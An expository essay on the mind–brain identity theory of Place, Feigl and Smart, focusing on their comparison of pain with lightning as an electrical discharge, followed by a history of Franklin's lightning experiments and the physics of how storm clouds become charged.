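# Is pain a brain process in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge? Scientific identity statements and the mind

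## What an identity statement is, and why materialists wanted one

People have always known lightning by sight, but they learned that it is an electrical discharge only in the last few centuries. "Lightning is an electrical discharge" is a theoretical identity statement, a claim, established by scientific inquiry, that something people know in an everyday way is the same thing as something a scientific theory describes. Other examples are "Table salt is sodium chloride" and "Visible light is electromagnetic radiation within a certain range of wavelengths."

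In the late 1950s, U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart proposed that a pain, or the experience of seeing something orange, is a process in the brain, in the same sense of "is" as in "lightning is an electrical discharge". This is the identity theory of mind. It is a form of materialism, the view that the world contains nothing over and above the physical. None of the three claimed to know which brain process a pain is. Later philosophers used "C-fibre stimulation" as a placeholder, after a class of thin nerve fibres that carry pain signals. The phrase is still used, though nobody defends it as physiology.

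### Strict identity

In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) specified that by "is" he meant strict identity, the relation a thing has only to itself, as 7 has it to the smallest prime number greater than 5. This is a stronger claim than that each kind of experience always accompanies a certain kind of brain process, which even someone who thinks experiences are something over and above the brain can accept. Correlation requires two things. In Smart's example, a detective can correlate footprints with burglars, but he can't correlate the burglar Bill Sikes with himself.

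Claims of strict identity can be tested with what philosophers call Leibniz's law: if A is B, then whatever is true of A is true of B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* gives the example of a professor of anatomy who is also the dean of the medical school. If the professor hiccups in lectures, so does the dean. In the same way, if a pain is a brain process going on between someone's ears, then the pain is going on there too, even if it doesn't feel that way.

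The test can also sink an identity, and many objections to the identity theory are attempts to find something true of experiences and false of every brain process. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* gives the standard example of the after-image, the patch of colour that lingers in view after one has looked at a bright light. An after-image can be green, and nothing in the brain turns green when somebody has one. (Place and Smart both replied that there is no green object in the case at all, only an experience like that of seeing something green.)

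A visitor may know that the professor hiccups in lectures but not that the dean does, even though they are the same man. This is not a counterexample to Leibniz's law, because philosophers restrict the law to features of the thing itself, and "known by the visitor to hiccup" depends on how the visitor thinks of him.

### Meaning, knowledge and possibility

Apart from lightning, the example Feigl and Smart used most comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning. The first describes a bright body seen before sunrise and the second a bright body seen after sunset, and a person could understand both without suspecting any connection. But both refer to the planet Venus. The identity theorists needed "pain" and "brain process" to differ in meaning but refer to the same thing.

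A truth is a priori if one can know it without observation or experiment. For example, anyone who understands the words can see that a square is an equilateral rectangle. The truth that the morning star is the evening star is a posteriori, because somebody had to watch the sky to find it out.

A truth is necessary if it could not have been otherwise and contingent if it could have been, regardless of what anyone knows about it. It is necessary, for example, that 7 is the smallest prime greater than 5. Feigl (1967) gives an example of a contingent identity in *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*, first published in 1958. The seat of the United States government is the city where, at 11 a.m. on 17 January 1956, the temperature was (say) 43 °F and the relative humidity 89 per cent. Both descriptions pick out Washington, but the weather there could easily have been different, in which case the second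 description would have picked out another city or none.

The last distinction is between types and tokens. The flash that struck a steeple last Tuesday is a token of lightning, a single event, while lightning in general is a type, a kind of event. Type identity, for pain, is the claim that pain is a physical kind, so that wherever there is pain there is (say) C-fibre stimulation, and vice versa. Token identity is the claim that each single pain is some physical event. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, type identity implies token identity but not the reverse, because a person's pain and a mollusc's pain could both be physical events without being events of the same physical kind. "The identity theory" usually means the type version, which is what Place, Feigl and Smart generally meant.

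In the 1950s philosophers tended to treat "a posteriori" and "contingent" as meaning the same thing. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place distinguished statements that are necessary because they are true by definition from contingent statements that "have to be verified by observation". He did not allow for a statement that people must discover by observation but that could not have been false. Smart also called the identity of lightning with a discharge contingent. In the same sentence he made the point about knowledge that he needed, which is that a person may know that something is an A without knowing that it is a B.

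In *Identity Theories*, a later survey, Place describes an older model of identity, which he named after Leibniz. On this model, every identity statement has the pattern "x = x", and a contingent identity makes no sense. Philosophers brought up on it expected a true identity to be necessary and knowable a priori. That would have ruled out "sensations are brain processes", which nobody could establish by reasoning alone. The identity theorists therefore turned to a model that Place named after Frege, on which an identity statement joins two names or descriptions of one individual. Place's example was that Bill Lycan is the American philosopher whom Place first met in Sydney in 1983. He called such statements contingent in two senses: one can suppose them false without contradiction, and they just happen to be true.

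The Lycan statement passes on both counts, because the two men might have met somewhere else. "Lightning is an electrical discharge" passes on the first, because we can suppose without contradiction that physicists have got lightning wrong. It does not follow that lightning, given that it is in fact electrical, could have been something else. Philosophers usually asked only whether denying a statement was contradictory, and let the answer settle what the words mean, what one can know without looking and what could have been otherwise. Feigl came close to seeing the difficulty. He spoke of logical and empirical identities, but added that "identity" has only one meaning and that he was really sorting the ways in which people ascertain one. Saul Kripke later separated the three questions, and Nagel, in *The Psychophysical Nexus*, adopts his view that analytic truths (those true by meaning),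 a priori truths and necessary truths do not coincide.

### Dualism, behaviourism and the after-image

The identity theorists wanted an identity because they disliked the alternatives. One was dualism, the view that experiences are something over and above anything physical. Descartes thought of the mind as an immaterial substance, but a dualist can hold merely that non-physical events accompany the events in the brain. Place quotes a version of dualism from the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who could understand the steps from sunlight entering the eye to electrical disturbance in the cortex as physical causation, but found nothing in them to explain why the person then sees the sun. He concluded that there are two series of events, one physico-chemical and one psychical, which at times interact. Epiphenomenalists, who are also dualists, hold that brain processes produce experiences but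 that experiences have no effects.

Smart found all this incredible. Science seemed to him to be on its way to explaining organisms, including human beings, as physico-chemical mechanisms, and dualism would leave sensations as the only exception. He also disliked the laws that dualism would require. He thought new basic laws of nature might well be discovered, but he expected them to govern simple constituents, and a law linking a sensation to a configuration of billions of neurons would be unlike anything so far known in science. Following Feigl, he called such sensations "nomological danglers" because they would hang loose from the network of natural laws. He admitted that this was largely "a confession of faith". It explains why he wanted the identity to hold, but someone who doesn't share his faith could reasonably ask for further reasons to accept it.

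Behaviourism seemed to offer a way out of dualism that did not require finding sensations in the brain. In the version that the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle made famous with *The Concept of Mind* (1949), most talk about the mind is about dispositions to behave. A disposition is a readiness to do something if certain conditions arise. A glass is brittle because it would break if struck, even if nothing is happening to it now. To want a drink is, roughly, to be ready to take one when it is offered, and to understand a rule is to be able to carry on with it correctly. On this account, wanting is not an inner event beyond this readiness, so there is nothing more to locate in the soul or the brain. Place and Smart had both learned from Ryle, and they continued to accept something like his account of believing, wanting and intending.

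Pains and after-images were harder to explain as dispositions. A disposition can last for years while nothing happens, but a throb of pain starts, goes on for ten seconds and stops. The person can notice it, hide it, or tell the doctor about it. Place wrote of an "intractable residue" of concepts, those of sensation, experience and mental imagery, that seemed to require some story about an inner process.

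Behaviourists could treat an itch as a passing propensity to scratch. They could also deny that "I am in pain" is a report, and treat it as a learned replacement for crying out, or in Smart's phrase "a sophisticated sort of wince". Smart found this suggestion in Wittgenstein and was tempted by it, because if nobody ever reports a sensation, there is nothing to leave outside physics. He preferred to test it on after-images because pain involves distress, and a behaviourist can make a fair case that distress is just a state of agitation. Someone with a yellowish-orange after-image may be perfectly calm, and she need not believe that there is an orange patch on the wall. The behaviourist has to say that she is expressing a temptation to say that there is one. It seemed to Smart that she was reporting something going on in her.

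He did not prove this, and neither did Place, who assumed for the purposes of his paper that behaviourists would not find a satisfactory account of the residue. Feigl came closer to giving a reason. A doctor can find out by purely behavioural tests whether a patient has a pain in the chest or can read fine print, but the patient has the pain and can report it on the basis of having it. A theory that leaves out the basis of the patient's report leaves out what needed explaining. Committed behaviourists would not have accepted this argument, but it persuaded others.

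Crawford's *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory* shows that the textbook history, in which identity theorists replaced the behaviourists' definitions with discoveries, is right only about Ryle's kind of behaviourism. The logical positivists of Vienna, whom textbooks also call behaviourists, allowed their translations to include empirical facts. When Carl Hempel "translated" the sentence "Paul has a toothache" in 1935, he included facts about Paul's blood pressure, digestion and central nervous system, which nobody learns from the meaning of "toothache". Rudolf Carnap likewise allowed such translations to rest on laws of nature. Unlike the later identity theorists, the positivists declined to ask what a toothache really is. Carnap thought that whether to speak of one event or two was a choice between languages, whereas Place, Feigl and Smart thought it was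 a question about the world.

### From different words to different things

If "I have a pain" is a report of something inner, dualism seemed to follow almost at once, by an argument with two premises:

1. "Pain" and "brain process" differ in meaning, and neither follows from the other.
2. Expressions that are unconnected in meaning stand for different things.
3. So a pain is not a brain process.

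The identity theorists fully accepted the premise about meaning. Place even gave evidence for it. He pointed out that people can describe their sensations without knowing that they have brain processes, that they check statements about the two in entirely different ways, and that it is not self-contradictory to say that someone has a pain while nothing is going on in his brain. Smart added that Aristotle, who thought the brain was an organ for cooling the body, could still truly say that something hurt.

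The argument therefore depended on inferring a difference in things from a difference in meaning. Smart suspected that part of this inference's appeal came from a crude picture of language on which the meaning of a word is the object it names, as "Fido" names the dog. On that picture, two meanings require two objects, so the morning star could not be the evening star. Smart imagined a nation of late risers who have never seen the morning star and who use "the evening star" without difficulty. They are talking about the same planet as everyone else. He replied in the same way to an objector who can imagine being turned to stone and still having aches and pains. Smart could imagine that lightning is a purely optical phenomenon, yet it is an electrical discharge.

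Place took the inference from different meanings to different things more seriously, and he thought it normally works. Whatever is red is coloured, and our words reflect this, since "red" implies "coloured". If every table in the world were a packing case, he argued, "table" would come to imply "packing case" too. So when two descriptions have no such link, one of the things described can usually exist without the other. The rule fails, in his view, where people can seldom if ever make the observations behind both descriptions at the same time, because the link then has no chance to form. Sensations and brain processes are such a case. If Place is right, the inference is a decent rule of thumb, but it cannot rule out an identity on grounds of logic alone.

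Crawford quotes Hilary Putnam making the point in 1957, two years before Smart. Putnam held that philosophers were right that "the sensation blue" cannot *mean* a physical state, but wrong to think that it cannot *be* one. The identity claim itself had already been made by Moritz Schlick, later Feigl's teacher in Vienna, who stated a version in 1918, and by the psychologist E. G. Boring, who published another in 1933. Place thought that Boring's version had made little impression partly because Frege's distinction between meaning and reference was still almost unknown outside Vienna. Boring also seemed committed to the view that experiences literally have the qualities they present, which would imply, by Leibniz's law, that some brain events are green and others putrid.

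Answering the argument from meaning leaves the identity possible without establishing it. At this stage Place claimed only that "consciousness is a process in the brain" is a reasonable scientific hypothesis, neither self-contradictory nor self-evident. Smart was least confident of his answer to a revived version of the argument, which he credited to the philosopher Max Black. Venus fits two descriptions because it has two features, being visible before sunrise and being visible after sunset. If a single process fits both "pain" and a neurophysiological description, it too should have a feature corresponding to each. The obvious candidate for "pain" is how the process feels to the person who has it, and the objector asks whether that feature is physical.

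## The table, the cloud and lightning: how Place, Feigl and Smart used the comparison

Place made the lightning comparison before he had developed the rest of the theory. In his 1954 paper *The Concept of Heed*, he wrote that the logical objections to calling consciousness a process in the brain are no greater than those to calling lightning a motion of electric charges. He worked out why that year in discussions at the University of Adelaide with Smart, C. B. Martin and D. A. T. Gasking. Smart was sympathetic but unconvinced. Place recalled that Smart accepted the theory only in the autumn of 1957, while teaching a graduate class on Ryle and Wittgenstein at Princeton. Smart's 1959 paper answers the objections he collected there.

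### Two uses of "is"

Place thought that philosophers had confused two uses of the word "is", which he called the "is" of definition and the "is" of composition. The first is used to define something, as in "A square is an equilateral rectangle". The second is used to say what something consists of, as in "His table is an old packing case" or "Her hat is a bundle of straw tied together with string".

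He used a test to separate both from the most ordinary use of "is", as in "Her hat is red". One can sensibly add "and nothing else" to the sentences about the square, the table and the straw, but "Her hat is red and nothing else" is nonsense, since a hat must also have some shape and size. He held that when a sentence passes the test, the words on each side of the "is" adequately characterise the same thing.

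Place wanted "Consciousness is a process in the brain" to pass the test without being a definition, and his table example shows that a sentence can do this. The table is an old packing case and nothing else, because there is no separate table resting on top of the packing case. But we have to look under the tablecloth to find this out, because we can't work it out from the word "table".

Place himself pointed out a limit of the example. It concerns a single table, whereas his claim about consciousness covers every conscious state. By his own rule about language, a link that held for every table would become part of the meaning of "table". A critic could therefore accept the packing case example and still insist that a general identity would have to be part of the meanings of the words. Place needed an example in which everything of one kind is also of another kind, even though the words for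 them are unconnected in meaning.

Place used clouds as an example of two descriptions that never become linked in meaning because nobody can check both at once. From a distance a cloud is a large fleecy mass that keeps changing shape. Close up, it is a mass of tiny particles in motion, usually water droplets, and nothing else. This is true of clouds in general, yet there is no contradiction in supposing that they consist of dense fibrous tissue, as they would have to for some of the things that happen on them in fairy stories. To see the droplets one has to be inside the cloud, where one can't see its outline and calls it fog or mist instead.

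It is easier to identify a cloud with its droplets than an experience with a brain process. Somebody climbing a hill into low cloud can keep looking all the way up, and the white mass never gives way to some other object. Place allowed that this continuity may be what establishes that the cloud and the droplets are one thing. Observing the cloud and observing the droplets are also the same sort of observation, since both need only ordinary eyesight. But however closely a person attends to a sensation, she will never notice nerve impulses crossing a thousand synapses.

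Looking more closely at a flash of lightning, unlike looking more closely at a cloud, never reveals what it consists of. People learn about the electric charges only through special scientific procedures. Lightning gave Place an example of a general claim whose two terms are unconnected in meaning, and in which everyday observation never shades into scientific observation. He therefore needed another reason to say that the two sets of observations are of one event. The reason he offered was that the theory of electricity explains why people see a flash.

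Pain still differs from lightning in one way. Anyone outdoors at the right moment can see the lightning, and anyone with the right equipment can detect the charges. But only one person has a given pain, and everyone else has to find out about it by other means. Place described this as a difference between two sets of operations, as with lightning, but Feigl thought there was more to it.

### Feigl's double knowledge

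Feigl called his view "twofold access" or "double knowledge". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Feigl*, he owed the core of it to Schlick, who had argued that immediate experience and the corresponding brain process are one reality that we refer to using two systems of concepts, psychological and physical.

Feigl used the distinction between acquaintance and description to explain how people can know one thing in two ways. The politician Anthony Eden had met Queen Elizabeth II, while Feigl had only read about her and seen pictures, but both knew something about the same woman. In a more relevant example, Feigl said he could sometimes hear whole passages of symphonies with his "inner ear", in their full tone colours. A skilful psychologist who never had such imagery could still find out a good deal about it, though not by acquaintance. Feigl thought it would be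 extravagant to say that he and the psychologist were talking about two processes that happened to go together.

On this view, a person in pain knows by acquaintance the same thing that a neurophysiologist knows by description. Feigl imagined an "autocerebroscope", a device that would show somebody a magnified picture of her own nerve currents while she attended to a feeling such as growing anger. If the pattern on the screen grew whenever the anger did, she would have the most direct evidence possible for the identity.

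Feigl compared the identity of mental states and brain processes with scientific identities like that of lightning and an electrical discharge, but with a reservation that later discussions of "the identity theorists" tend to leave out. He sorted identities discovered by observation according to what supports them. Some are accidental, like that of the seat of government with the city that had a certain temperature one morning. Others rest on a law. For example, we can identify a metal described by how well it conducts heat with one described by how well it conducts electricity, because a law connects the two properties. The rest depend on a scientific theory, and his examples were table salt and sodium chloride, light and electromagnetic waves, and units of heredity and genes.

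His most detailed example of how we can find a new description for something we already know about comes from medicine. Doctors had the concept of general paresis before anyone had seen the spirochaete, the spiral bacterium that causes it. They thought of the disease as whatever produced a certain set of symptoms. Once they had bacteriological evidence, they could identify the disease they had been diagnosing all along, and could diagnose it even in a patient who lacked many of the usual symptoms.

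Feigl called both descriptions in cases like this intersubjective, meaning that any competent observer can check them. He warned that only "superficial reflection" would tempt us to put the identity of sensations and brain processes straight into the same class. He split that identity into two. The experience is the same thing as the state that a psychologist infers from a person's circumstances and behaviour, and that inferred state is the same thing as some process in the brain. The second identification resembles the discovery about paresis, because any investigator can use both of its descriptions. The first is unlike anything on Feigl's list of scientific identities, because it joins what one person has to what everybody else infers.

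He made the same point about a bell that someone sees, touches and hears. The sight, the feel and the sound are three sorts of evidence for one bell, and a theory of the bell and of our senses can explain them all. Feigl called this analogy misleading for sensations, because a person simply has a pain, without relying on evidence for it. If he was right, the comparison with lightning is misleading in the same respect, since the sight of a flash is evidence of something in the sky. Lightning would then be an example of two terms with one referent, but it would help rather little in explaining how a person knows her own pain.

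Feigl nonetheless thought that the identity held, and that much of the resistance to it came from a mistake about the physical side. In his view, the neurophysiologist's terms refer to the processes actually going on, which physical science describes only indirectly. We are also acquainted with a very few of these processes, namely our own experiences. But people who hear "brain process" picture the grey mass that a surgeon sees in an opened skull, which is only how a brain looks. Feigl compared taking this appearance for what the terms refer to with confusing smoke with fire.

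This reverses Smart's comparison. Smart thought that we learn the true nature of lightning from science and will learn that of sensations the same way, whereas Feigl thought that we learn something about the brain process from having the experience that the science leaves open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Australians took the physical as unproblematic and tried to reduce the mental to it, while Feigl took the mental as unproblematic and tried to fit it into a physical picture of the world. Place thought that Feigl "recanted" when the essay came out as a book in 1967 because he had never shaken off an old prejudice in favour of describing the world from experience outwards. Feigl admitted only to second and third thoughts, and still found the basic idea plausible, provided that someone reformulated it more carefully.

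### Smart's replies

Smart wanted an example in which the two descriptions apply to exactly one thing at one time. We may say that a successful general "is" the small boy who once stole some apples, but all we mean is that the general and the boy are stages of one life. An objector could say the same of the morning and evening stars, that they are earlier and later stages of one planet. Smart tried to block this by putting the two groups of stargazers in England and New Zealand, so that they could be looking at the planet at the same moment. (The astronomy is shaky. For months at a time Venus is normally either a morning star everywhere or an evening star everywhere.)

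He then offered lightning, which he called a more plausible example. The flash and the electrical discharge that science describes are one thing.

Smart used the example in the same way against several objections. He replaced the sensation in the objector's argument with lightning, and the brain process with an electrical discharge. If the new argument would prove that lightning is not an electrical discharge, the original argument must be flawed.

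Smart considers the objection that an illiterate peasant can talk about his aches while knowing nothing of neurophysiology, so the aches can't be processes in his brain. He replies that the same peasant can talk about lightning while knowing nothing of electricity. In *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, a reassessment for the fiftieth anniversary of Smart's paper, Polger observes that Smart tied this reply to the old link between "a posteriori" and "contingent", which most identity theorists since Kripke have rejected. The reply works without that link, because the peasant's ignorance is a fact about him and doesn't show that his aches aren't brain processes.

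A more cautious objector may say that present-day physiology could turn out to be as wrong as the ancient theory that connected the mind with the heart. In that case, the objector argues, we can't have been reporting brain processes when we reported sensations. Smart replied that physicists could also give up the electrical theory of lightning, though this is highly unlikely. The possibility that people are mistaken about lightning doesn't change what they are seeing when they see it.

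Smart answered the objection about being turned to stone in the same way, but he spent more effort on an objection that developed from it. He owed this one to C. B. Martin, who had since dropped it, and its slogan is "What can be composed of nothing cannot be composed of anything." According to this objection, if the identity is contingent, an experience could have occurred without any accompanying physical process, whether in the brain, the heart or the kidneys. It would then have been composed of nothing, and something that can exist while composed of nothing cannot be the sort of thing that has a composition.

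Smart suspected that the objector was picturing a ghostly entity, in which case the experience does consist of something, namely ghost stuff. The objector might answer that experiences are simple and have no parts. But the same reasoning would let us settle a priori whether matter consists of atoms, as Democritus held, or divides without end, as Descartes held, and it would be odd if we could. So in Smart's view there are two hypotheses, that experiences consist of ghost stuff and that they consist of brain stuff, and being able to imagine the first doesn't refute the second. That is a fair answer to someone who argues from imagination to fact. But it assumes that imagining a pain without a brain process is like imagining that the electrical theory of lightning is false, an assumption Kripke later attacked.

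The lightning comparison gives little help with two of the other objections Smart considers. Both start from something true of experiences but not of lightning, so replacing experiences with lightning doesn't produce a matching argument.

One objection to the identity theory is that a movement of molecules in the brain can be swift or slow, straight or circular, while it makes no sense to call the experience of seeing yellow any of these. Lightning doesn't raise this problem, because people could always call a flash quick or crooked. Smart instead compared the words "somebody" and "the doctor". They work differently in sentences, but if somebody telephoned and it was the doctor, only one person telephoned. We have not yet given "a circular experience" a meaning. If the identity theory is true, we could adopt a convention that gives it one, adding to our present rules for talking about experiences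 without changing them.

Place later supported this with a scientific precedent. It must once have sounded very odd to say that light consists of waves, or to describe differences of colour as differences of wavelength, and now nobody notices. But he thought this defence covers only the features that science adds to the everyday description. A scientific description has to add some, or it would explain nothing, so parts of it are bound to sound strange at first. It must also account for the features that the everyday description already mentions. So if something we say of experiences still sounds absurd when said of a brain process, we can't blame unfamiliarity, and the scientific account has, at least at first sight, failed to capture its subject. This is a significant concession, because the troublesome features of pain, such as its hurting, are ones that we already ascribe to it.

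The other objection is that experiences are private. Several people can observe the same brain process, but only the person having an experience can report it from the inside. And if Smith sincerely says that he has an orange after-image, and hasn't made a slip of the tongue, he can't be wrong, though a scientist looking into his brain can be. Nobody has this sort of authority about lightning. Smart replied that Smith's authority comes from a rule of language. Until the brain theory is much better and more widely accepted, our only test of what Smith is experiencing is what he says, so we accept it. This makes his authority provisional. A dualist will probably reply that we adopted the rule because Smith really is in a special position.

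The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Place had a different explanation, which he got from Martin. Someone who says "I see a bent oar" is making a claim about an oar and may well be wrong. Saying "It looks to me as if there is a bent oar" claims much less, so the speaker has much less to get wrong. On this account, reports of experience are safer than other reports but could still be mistaken, and being safer doesn't show that they are about a special kind of object.

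### Made of, or the same as?

Smart said that a sensation is strictly identical with a brain process, whereas Place said that consciousness *consists* of brain processes. Place said he was confused for a long time about whether these were two ways of saying the same thing. The relations are different, because if A is the same thing as B, then B is the same thing as A, but a cloud consists of droplets and droplets don't consist of a cloud. Polger reads Smart's word "strict" as ruling out the views that sensations are merely made of brain processes or merely occupy the same place at the same time as them.

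Droplets evaporate from Place's cloud and others form while it drifts on, so by Leibniz's law the cloud is not the same thing as any particular collection of droplets. The parts must also be arranged in the right way, so even a complete list of a thing's parts doesn't describe the thing. Place later held that once we specify the arrangement, we can say either that the thing consists of its parts so arranged or that it is the same thing as its parts so arranged.

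Lightning fits strict identity better than the cloud does, but only if we identify it with the motion of electric charges and not with the charges themselves. The charges existed before the flash and still exist afterwards, so lightning is not identical with them. Their motion is an event, and there is no obvious obstacle to its being the same event as the flash in the sky. This motion, the whole discharge, has smaller motions as its parts, so Place could also say that lightning consists of them. Applied to pain, this would mean that a pain is identical with an entire organised process in the brain, and that no single nerve impulse is a pain.

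Place thought that composition and strict identity were both useful formulations. Talk of composition draws attention to the examples of clouds, lightning and water, which he considered much closer to the mental case than the morning star or his own table, because they concern whole classes of things. It also makes it natural that the droplets explain the look of the cloud and not the other way round. But it could let dualism in through the back door, if someone says that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts and that the extra part is the mind. Strict identity, he wrote, keeps that door "firmly closed".

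He also came to think that general statements about what things are made of don't stay contingent. Once everyone knows that water is H2O, people stop counting anything with a different composition as water, and the statement becomes true by definition. He expected the same to happen with the word "experience" if scientists ever established which brain processes experiences are. The gap in meaning that the critics relied on would then be temporary.

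### Where is a thought?

The flash and the discharge happen in the same place at the same time, and Malcolm (1964), in *Scientific Materialism and the Identity Theory*, suspected that the whole comparison depended on this. He argued that Place would not be ready to call a cloud identical with a mass of particles without assuming that the particles occupy the same region as the cloud at the same time. Likewise, if every flash came a noticeable moment after a discharge, we would say that the discharge caused the flash. But a sudden thought that today is Tuesday has a time and, as we ordinarily talk, no place in the body, so we can't say that it happens in the same place as a brain process. *Malcolm and Smart on Brain-Mind Identity* (1967) summarises Malcolm's charge as being that Smart's theory is unintelligible and so "not even false".

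The difficulty was older than Malcolm's paper. Boring wrote in 1933 that two events which always occur together at the same time and place are one event. He admitted that the correlations between mind and body, as people then formulated them, were only correlations in time, not in space. He thought this made the need to identify them "no less urgent", but that gives little reason to think they are identical.

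Smart's 1959 remarks about circular experiences already contained his answer. He held that we may extend our usage so that it makes sense to describe an experience in terms that suit physical processes, including terms for location. Jerome Shaffer applied this idea to thoughts in 1961. If scientists discovered a one-to-one correspondence between thoughts and brain processes, he argued, we could adopt a rule that a thought is located wherever the corresponding brain process is. Malcolm professed to admire this technique but rejected it. Given where the rule comes from, he said, "the thought is in the left side of the brain" could only be shorthand for "the brain process that goes with the thought is there".

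Malcolm is right that a location we have stipulated can't be evidence for the identity. People could already see roughly where a lightning flash was, so they could find out whether the discharge was in the same place, and it might not have been. We have no independent location for thoughts to compare with that of brain processes. But this doesn't show that the identity is false or senseless. Thoughts may have a location even though we aren't in the habit of saying where they are, and Place made the general point that an experience may have properties its owner knows nothing about. If thoughts are brain processes, they were in people's heads before anyone adopted a convention for saying so.

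Pains raise the opposite problem, since we do say where they are, and a pain in the foot seems to be in the wrong place to be a brain process. Malcolm noted that philosophers couldn't agree on whether such a pain is a mental event. Identity theorists answered by distinguishing a pain from having the pain. Someone who has lost a foot may still have a pain "in the foot". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what occurs is an experience as of a pain in the foot, and that experience could be in the brain. The drawback of this answer is that, strictly speaking, there are no pains in feet.

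### How much the comparison was meant to show

Smart said that his paper aimed to show that no philosophical arguments compel us to be dualists. The lightning example suits this aim because one case of true premises leading to a false conclusion is enough to show that a pattern of argument is unreliable. The peasant who knows about lightning but not about electricity is such a case.

But an unreliable argument can still have a true conclusion. The peasant can also talk about lightning without having heard of potatoes, which doesn't prove that lightning isn't a potato, even though that conclusion is true. In the same way, a dualist whose arguments all fail may be right about sensations, and Smart called the dualist's hypothesis "perfectly intelligible". He appealed to the simplicity of the identity theory to argue that a sensation not only could be a brain process but is one. Place appealed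 to the kind of evidence that had led scientists to identify lightning with an electrical discharge.

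## How lightning was found to be an electrical discharge

Place and Smart took it as settled that lightning is electrical, and said little about how this had been established. In the 1740s it was still a conjecture. Experimenters could make sparks by rubbing a spinning glass globe and collecting the charge on insulated metal, and could store the charge in a Leyden jar, a glass bottle with metal foil round the outside and a wire running in through the neck. The sparks looked like tiny flashes of lightning, but the resemblance was weak evidence that lightning was electrical.

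### From likenesses to a jar

In a notebook entry for 7 November 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles what he called the electrical fluid. Both give light of the same colour, move swiftly along a crooked path, pass through metals, make a crack and can exist in water or ice. Both also tear apart the bodies they pass through, kill animals, melt metals, set things on fire and leave a smell of sulphur. Within a year he had melted gold leaf with a discharge and stunned a hen, which was blind when it recovered, as people struck by lightning sometimes are.

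This argument from analogy is not strong by itself, since exploding gunpowder also agrees with lightning on about half of the list, including the smell. Franklin saw that he needed a property he had not yet been able to compare. He had found that a needle held a foot away from a large charged tube drained it silently, whereas a blunt piece of iron had to come within three inches and then took the charge with a loud crack. Nobody knew whether pointed metal would also drain whatever is in a thundercloud. Lightning and electricity agreed in every other property he had compared, so he thought they would probably agree in this one too, and he called for the experiment to be made.

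In a letter of 1750, Franklin published a design for testing whether the clouds that contain lightning are electrified. A sentry box on top of a tower would hold an insulating stand with a pointed iron rod rising twenty or thirty feet into the air. If the clouds were electrified, a man on the stand should become charged and give off sparks when they passed low overhead. Franklin thought the man would be in no danger, but according to Molloy's *Lightning, Thunder and Lightning Conductors*, a set of lectures from the late nineteenth century, a flash killed Professor Richman of St Petersburg in August 1753 while he was bending over a similar apparatus.

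The French naturalist Thomas-François Dalibard set up the first trial of the experiment at Marly, outside Paris. He used a forty-foot iron rod, held in place with silk cords, whose lower end stood on a small plank resting on three wine bottles. On 10 May 1752 he was away, and a retired dragoon named Coiffier was keeping watch. Coiffier heard thunder, ran to the rod and drew two sparks from it with a wire. He sent for the village priest, who hurried over through the hail and drew sparks at least six times in about four minutes. They were bluish, smelled of sulphur and made a noise like a key striking the rod. The sparks stopped when the cloud had passed. Three days later, in a report reprinted in Franklin's works, Dalibard told the Academy of Sciences in Paris that the matter of thunder was incontestably the same as that of electricity.

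Dalibard claimed more than he had shown. His rod gave sparks when a storm cloud was overhead, which is good evidence that storm clouds are electrified. But there had been only one clap of thunder. Eight days later his colleague de Lor drew sparks from a taller rod in Paris under a cloud that produced no thunder or lightning. In London that July, John Canton got no sparks from his apparatus until after the third clap of thunder. The sparks were therefore correlated with clouds, but only loosely with lightning flashes.

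Franklin's October 1752 account of the kite experiment is mostly instructions. The kite is a silk handkerchief on a cedar cross, with a foot of sharp wire at the top. It flies on twine, and a key hangs where the twine meets a silk ribbon. The experimenter holds the ribbon indoors to keep it dry. In this account, the loose fibres of the twine stand on end as a thundercloud comes over, and sparks stream from the key once rain has wetted the twine, but lightning doesn't strike the kite.

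The experimenter can then charge a Leyden jar at the kite's key and use it for anything that people do with a jar charged from a glass globe, such as setting fire to spirits. Franklin wrote that this "completely demonstrated" the sameness of lightning and electric matter. This step was important because sparks from a rod were only one more likeness, whereas he could put a charge stored in a jar through every test for electricity that he knew.

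Franklin described the best of these tests in September 1753. He charged one jar from a rod on his house during a storm and another, equally, from his glass globe. He then stood the jars a few inches apart and hung a cork ball on a silk thread between their wires. If both jars had the same kind of charge, the ball would pick some up from one of them and both would then repel it. If their charges were opposite, it would swing back and forth between them until both were discharged. On 12 April 1753 it swung briskly. He got the same result in eight later storms and concluded that clouds are always negative, but on 6 June he found a positive one and revised "always" to "most commonly". This is much better evidence than his 1749 list of similarities, because there would be no reason to expect two substances that merely resembled each other to cancel out.

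Franklin believed that electrical fluid passed between the cloud and the rod. On the modern view, the cloud's electric field makes charge leak from the rod's point into the air, which leaves the rod with a charge of the same sign as the cloud's. The jar therefore didn't need to contain anything from the cloud, but Franklin's conclusion still holds because charge is the same thing wherever it comes from.

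Franklin had some evidence about the lightning flash itself as well as the clouds. He had fitted his rod with two bells that rang when it was charged. They often rang when there was only a dark cloud overhead, but a flash would sometimes silence them at once or start them ringing, as one would expect if a flash suddenly changes the charge overhead. Then, in 1754, he visited a church in Newbury, New England, that lightning had struck. A thin wire ran from the bell down to the clock. The lightning had wrecked the steeple above and below the wire. Between the bell and the clock it had followed the metal, as electricity does, destroying the wire but leaving the floors and plaster almost unharmed.

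Even so, Franklin was "still at a loss" in 1755 about how clouds become charged. More than a century later, before physicists had discovered the electron, Molloy told his audience that he was "utterly unable" to say what an electrical discharge consists of, though he regarded these experiments as a demonstration.

### What happens in a flash

Storm clouds become charged through collisions between ice particles. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Why a warmer world could see more lightning strikes* (2026) describes how water droplets below freezing point freeze onto ice particles and form soft pellets called graupel. When these pellets collide with small ice crystals, charge passes between them. Updraughts carry the crystals, which are usually positive, to the top of the cloud, while the heavier pellets, usually negative, stay lower down. Why such collisions transfer charge is part of a wider puzzle, as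 Conover (2026) reports in *Static electricity is a mystery, and scientists are all charged up* that scientists know very little about the origins of static electricity in general.

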